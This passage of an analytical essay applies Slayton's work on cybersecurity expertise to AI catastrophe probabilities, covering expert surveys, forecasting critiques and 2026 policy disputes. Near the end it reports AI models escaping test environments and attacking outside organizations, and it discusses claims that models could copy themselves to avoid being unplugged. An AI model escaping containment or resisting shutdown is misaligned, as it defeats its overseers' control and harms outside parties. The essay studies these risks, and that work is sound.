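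Schneier recommends her article in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations* but still holds that attack is generally easier on the internet, because networks are complex and the attacker chooses the time and method. Researchers are now having the same argument about AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) cites Slayton in noting that scholars tend to think offense has the advantage but do not all agree, and it does not try to settle the question. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) finds credible commentators on both sides. Some expect AI to make it possible to verify all software mathematically. That may happen at well-equipped companies, but it is a remote prospect for organizations with old software and few security staff. If so, the same AI models could favor defenders at one company and attackers at another, as Slayton's definition allows.

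### Experts who break things

If nobody can say how likely an intrusion is, a client has little basis for judging whether a security expert has done a good job. This is the central problem of *Shadowing Cybersecurity* (2023), CISAC's announcement of a talk by Slayton. It contrasts security experts, who have no such probability to offer, with engineers who can show that a missile hits its target with a certain probability or that chips fail at a known rate. Given the Patriot missile's record, the comparison overstates how well missile engineers can do this.

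Slayton's working hypothesis is that these experts established their authority by making risks "visible and apparently controllable". The word "apparently" matters because a client who has watched a consultant break in and then close the hole may well feel safer, even if many other holes remain.

Slayton's book, which is meant to present the full evidence for the hypothesis, does not seem to have come out yet. Human Centered described it in 2023 as soon to appear, but CISAC's biography of Slayton still listed it as a current project in April 2026.

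One case she has discussed in public is the Morris worm. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program onto the internet, apparently as an experiment to show how open the network was. A programming mistake made it spread out of control and tie up so many servers that the internet largely stopped working. Morris had dramatically exposed a weakness, but he became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Breaking in is therefore not enough to create authority, because someone whose opinion matters also has to accept the intruder as an expert instead of a criminal.

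Slayton and Lilly Muller make a similar point in the introduction to a collection of essays, *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* (2024). They treat expertise more as a relationship between experts, other people and the things the experts claim to understand than as a stock of knowledge. Experts' authority "ultimately derives from their ability to persuade other powerful actors" that they have special knowledge and skills. They can do this with a spectacular break-in or by keeping a network running reliably.

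In this account, experts can have authority that has little to do with their results. Slayton remarked to Markoff that the more the security industry fails, the more it profits, because every breach makes clients more willing to pay for protection. Markoff had watched the industry's conferences grow every year while security got worse. A bridge builder whose bridges kept collapsing would lose clients, but security experts never promised that the system would hold, so a breach at one company can help them sell protection to others.

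### What experts can offer instead of proof

After the Morris worm, the Defense Department officials who managed the internet's development could have imposed strict rules about access to the network. By Slayton's account, they understood this option and rejected it because they wanted the network to remain easy to change. They expected more break-ins, paid for further security research, and set up computer emergency response teams to limit the damage. The teams could promise a competent response when things went wrong, but not that the network would be secure.

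In later work on how organizations govern information security, Slayton generalizes from arrangements of this kind. She argues that a network of people and organizations can handle uncertainty better when it is more able to draw others into a common program and to cut ties with those who undermine it. The response teams illustrate the first ability, and a case from the 2024 collection illustrates the second. Software from Kaspersky, a Moscow antivirus company, downloaded hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency. Kaspersky called this an accident, but the United States and its allies said it served the Russian government. The US government banned Kaspersky from its networks. As Slayton and her colleagues present the episode, the problem was that American officials did not trust the company to be on their side. Its technical skill was not at issue, since its software had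 found the tools, and an estimate of its error rate would not have helped.

A government that cuts ties with a skilled foreign company still loses whatever that company would have detected, and it has no reliable way to compare this loss with the danger it avoided. Organizations that cannot calculate a risk can use Slayton's approach to decide what to build, but it gives them little help in deciding how much to spend.

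The history of computer security counts against the popular version of the thesis, in which whoever produces numbers wins. Regulators could demand an ALE from every agency, and they got a method for producing one. But they could not make practitioners believe the results, and the figures never established whose judgment about security should prevail. This is roughly what the more careful version predicts, because Courtney's formula looked like a codified rule but left the decisive input to intuition.

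Encryption is a harder case for the careful version, because experts had a calculation that others could check. A cipher with keys of a fixed length has a known number of possible keys, so anyone can work out how long a computer of a given speed would need to try them all. In the 1970s the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman used such reasoning to criticize the government's proposed Data Encryption Standard, arguing that computers would probably be able to break it within five to ten years. Slayton told Markoff that they were right and that their criticism was very influential. Yet the National Bureau of Standards listed the cipher among its federal standards in 1979. Slayton said the National Security Agency helped keep the encryption from being too good, and a sound calculation could not by itself overcome the agency's preference for a weaker cipher.

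## AI risk, 2020–2026: probability estimates and who is heard

Slayton doubts that anyone can calculate the risks of artificial intelligence the way cryptographers could calculate how long a cipher would resist attack. Her essay *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) starts from the US Defense Department's 2018 AI strategy, which called for "calculated risk taking" but contained almost nothing about what those risks might be. Slayton wrote that the risks "cannot be reliably calculated", because they emerge from the arbitrary complexity of information systems.

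### Slayton on military AI

In Slayton's account, designers of an AI system rely on a model of how the machine gathers and processes information and a model of how people will work with it. Designers can get either model wrong, and adversaries can exploit either one, which gives four kinds of risk.

The Patriot's timing error is her example of an accidental flaw in the machine's model. Her example of deliberate manipulation is Operation Igloo White, in which American forces dropped sensors into the jungle during the Vietnam War to detect trucks, voices and urine. The North Vietnamese could fool the sensors with empty trucks and animals. Drone operators illustrate a flawed model of how people and machines work together. They have mistaken armed men on their way to a wedding for attackers because they followed set assumptions about what looks suspicious. Social media train users to like and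 follow without thinking, which makes them easier for bots to manipulate.

Slayton's remedy is for organizations to keep updating the models as circumstances change and for people to keep questioning the assumptions behind them, neither of which requires probabilities. This suits failures that an organization can survive and learn from. It offers less protection against a failure that leaves nobody able to make the correction, which is what many AI safety researchers fear. These researchers study how advanced AI could cause serious harm, including by escaping human control, and how to prevent it.

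The essay appeared in a collection on international security. In *Policy Roundtable*, its editors, Horowitz, Kahn and Ruhl, expected some of AI's biggest effects to come from misplaced trust in algorithms, not from superintelligence. Slayton does not appear to have written since about AI safety researchers or the probability of an AI catastrophe, so what follows applies her thesis to those subjects rather than reporting her view.

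### What surveys of experts have found

A catastrophe probability, or p(doom), is an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (people trained in methods that improve predictions of world events) spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, called it the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind, though they distrust the results. A 2023 survey simply asked AI researchers for their estimates, and Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

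Two newer studies used more structured methods. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a standing panel gave separate forecasts for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it soon matches or surpasses the best humans.

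| Who answered | Outcome | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, middle 90% from 0% to 70% | Kauk |
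| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years | Mean 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

Some of the variation comes from the definitions, which range from a $100 billion loss to extinction. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median probability of a tenth of humanity dying by the same year was 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress.

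But experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' medians differed about eightfold. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which estimates from "concerned" and "skeptical" groups differed 250-fold. By comparison, federal guidelines for annual loss expectancy in the 1970s treated a tenfold error as tolerable in most cases.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. When organizers of a Harvard event asked their audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced considerably since 2023.

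### Should governments use the estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. Car insurers can justify a probability by counting similar accidents, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgment, which a forecaster can support only by pointing to a good record on other questions.

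Narayanan and Kapoor then show that a good forecasting record is almost no evidence of accuracy on rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one forecast in a hundred, and the penalty each time is tiny. Their average scores under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, differ by roughly 0.0001, while chance moves the score for a single event by about 0.3. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster is better.

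Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that an unexplained hunch is not enough, even when expressed as a number. Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent, which is about a thousand times higher than Narayanan and Kapoor would consider optimistic.

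Defenders of forecasting reply that officials must decide anyway, and that refusing to state a probability only hides the one they are assuming. In an invented example, delaying a new model would cost $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. Officials who reject it as too expensive are assuming a smaller reduction, even if they don't write that down. Words like "negligible" also mean different things to different people. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if the risk is so uncertain.

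The reply is right that nobody can avoid an implicit estimate, but that does not make the usual catastrophe probability useful. In the example, officials need to know how much the delay would reduce the risk, and they cannot learn that from a p(doom) of 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues come closer because they asked experts about two scenarios. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years. With pragmatic safety measures, only five risks remained above 10 percent.

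### Are the estimates a disciplinary repertoire?

Forecasters have codified rules, including procedures for collecting opinions anonymously, formulas for combining them and scoring rules for rewarding accuracy. A single percentage also appears to separate the technical question of how likely a disaster is from the political question of what to do about it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure of 10 percent "sounds scientific" and lends authority to an otherwise wild claim.

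However, these rules cover how to collect and score answers, not how to work one out. Any physicist in the SDI debate would have calculated the same 2.5 percent from a weapon's range and the size of the Earth, but two forecasters with the same facts about AI could still reach different estimates. Participants in the 2022 tournament explained their estimates at length, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor they did not use quantitative models, and few changed their minds despite cash incentives for persuading others. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. In Slayton's terms, forecasters have part of a repertoire but cannot make disciplined projections about an AI catastrophe.

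More agreement among estimates would not necessarily fill the gap. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10 percent, with 90 percent of the answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that human forecasters' estimates might converge for a similar reason, because everyone starts from the same published medians.

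### Capability tests and risk models

AI researchers can measure what a model does in a test, and others can repeat the test. The research organization METR, for example, measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they take a human. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict this measure, so the forecasts can be checked later. Narayanan and Kapoor favor such forecasts but warn that a measurable milestone can be the wrong one. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 percent. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, and we cannot tell from exam results even whether AI will replace workers.

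The same difficulty affects tests of dangerous behavior. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated tactical nuclear strikes in 95 percent of simulated crises. The percentage is a real measurement, but it doesn't show how an actual crisis would develop or whether leaders would follow the advice. Slayton had a similar worry about missile tests that did not resemble combat.

Risk models are supposed to connect such measurements to actual harm. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a formula common in national security, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. To calculate risk this way, an analyst has to estimate the three factors separately. The report concedes that this becomes hard if an AI system escapes control, because the weakness in human oversight then also creates the threat. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes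 that experts write detailed scenarios of disasters and then assign losses and probabilities to them. The experts have to use their judgment both to choose the scenarios and to assign the probabilities, and the proposal starts from the premise that nobody can list all the relevant events.

Lohn's method makes ignorance part of the calculation. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you have evidence for a star on one side in six, which Lohn calls Belief. A star is possible on four sides in six, which is its Plausibility. The gap between the two comes from the three sides you have not seen.

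For AI, Lohn replaces an expert's single probability with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Two experts who both say "25 percent" may mean different things. One may be 25 percent certain of catastrophe and 75 percent certain of safety. The other may have almost no evidence, but find that it favors safety three to one, which gives 0.001 for catastrophe, 0.003 for safety and 0.996 for ignorance.

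The analyst then discounts each expert for reliability. If an expert assigns 20 percent to catastrophe and 80 percent to safety, and the analyst considers the expert 30 percent reliable, the numbers become 0.06 for catastrophe, 0.24 for safety and 0.70 for ignorance. Belief in a catastrophe is then 6 percent, and its Plausibility is 1 − 0.24, or 76 percent. If the analyst considers the expert 60 percent reliable, the range narrows to between 12 and 52 percent. The result therefore depends on two judgments, the expert's estimate and the analyst's rating of the expert, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check either against. The method is a clear improvement on a bare p(doom) because officials can see how much of the answer is ignorance, but it does not make the risk calculable.

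### Safety researchers and security experts

Without an accepted way to calculate the risk, much depends on who the experts are. A 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with its own ways of deciding what to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor use the study to explain why AI safety researchers give so much weight to forecasting, while most scientists rely on peer review. They conclude that outsiders need not defer to the community. But many of its members also have authority that has little to do with forecasting, because they work at the companies that build the most advanced systems and have seen those systems before the public.

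In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. According to Fortune (2026), he added that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Unlike the shadowing that Slayton describes in cybersecurity, Hubinger's statements made a danger more visible without making it seem controllable.

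Several security experts disputed the warnings that month. Coxon had said that people could not unplug an advanced model, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that the most capable models run only on what are effectively supercomputers, so there was "a zero chance" of their running in the wild. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, also quotes Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within six to twelve months AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the internet. Martin called this "not a credible warning" because it came with no explanation of how the network would work, survive or escape the police.

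Like the physicists who argued against SDI, Tait allows that the software may be very capable but questions whether the hardware would permit the feat. Tait's argument is weaker than theirs because the amount of computing a model needs depends on current engineering, not on a law of nature, and that need would not stop a model that broke into another company's data center. Martin's objection is harder to answer because Martin asks for the steps of the attack, which security specialists could then check one by one.

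Safety researchers ask what a highly capable model will try to do, and worry that nobody can reliably predict or shape that. Security experts focus on what the model can reach, and want to limit its permissions and watch for unusual activity, as they would with any untrusted program. When AI models broke out of test environments in 2026 and attacked outside organizations, safety researchers could attribute the attacks to the models' misbehavior, while security experts could attribute them to badly secured tests.

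*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (October 2026) rejected the choice between these explanations and called for both more predictable models and stronger containment. The 420 scientists who signed it include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the cryptographer Dan Boneh. They wanted developers to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default, and an international body to set standards and track containment failures.

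The letter gives no probability of catastrophe, but its recommendations could eventually help experts calculate some risks. A public record of failures would show how often models escape and under what conditions, though it would not be enough to estimate the chance of a much larger disaster.

### Attention and policy in 2026

In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed the best-known warning about AI, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability estimate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as evidence of a broad consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor, who strongly disagree with the statement, praised its bluntness and wished that other experts would also drop "the charade of quantification." The signatories'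 eminence probably gave the statement more influence than a percentage would have.

The September 2026 warnings allow a rough comparison between warnings with and without numbers. Hubinger's figure made the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, also made news that week by speaking of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Numbers make good headlines, but a warning can evidently make news without one. Coxon's resignation started the episode, much as Parnas's had drawn attention to SDI's software. Despite the attention, a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction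 warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Incidents seem to have influenced people more than probability estimates did. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Fortune reported that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. By November, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

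In June, the US government had already barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) traces the decision to fears that China would gain access and to a call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse the restrictions, arguing that they would weaken American cyber defenses.

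If Axios is right, rivalry with China and a powerful executive mattered more than any estimated probability of catastrophe, and the officials acted without the support of many cybersecurity experts. That would support Webber's complaint that Slayton pays too little attention to lobbying. But reporters writing within days of a decision rarely know all the reasons for it. Slayton could draw on government records for SDI, and nobody outside the administration yet has comparable records for June 2026.
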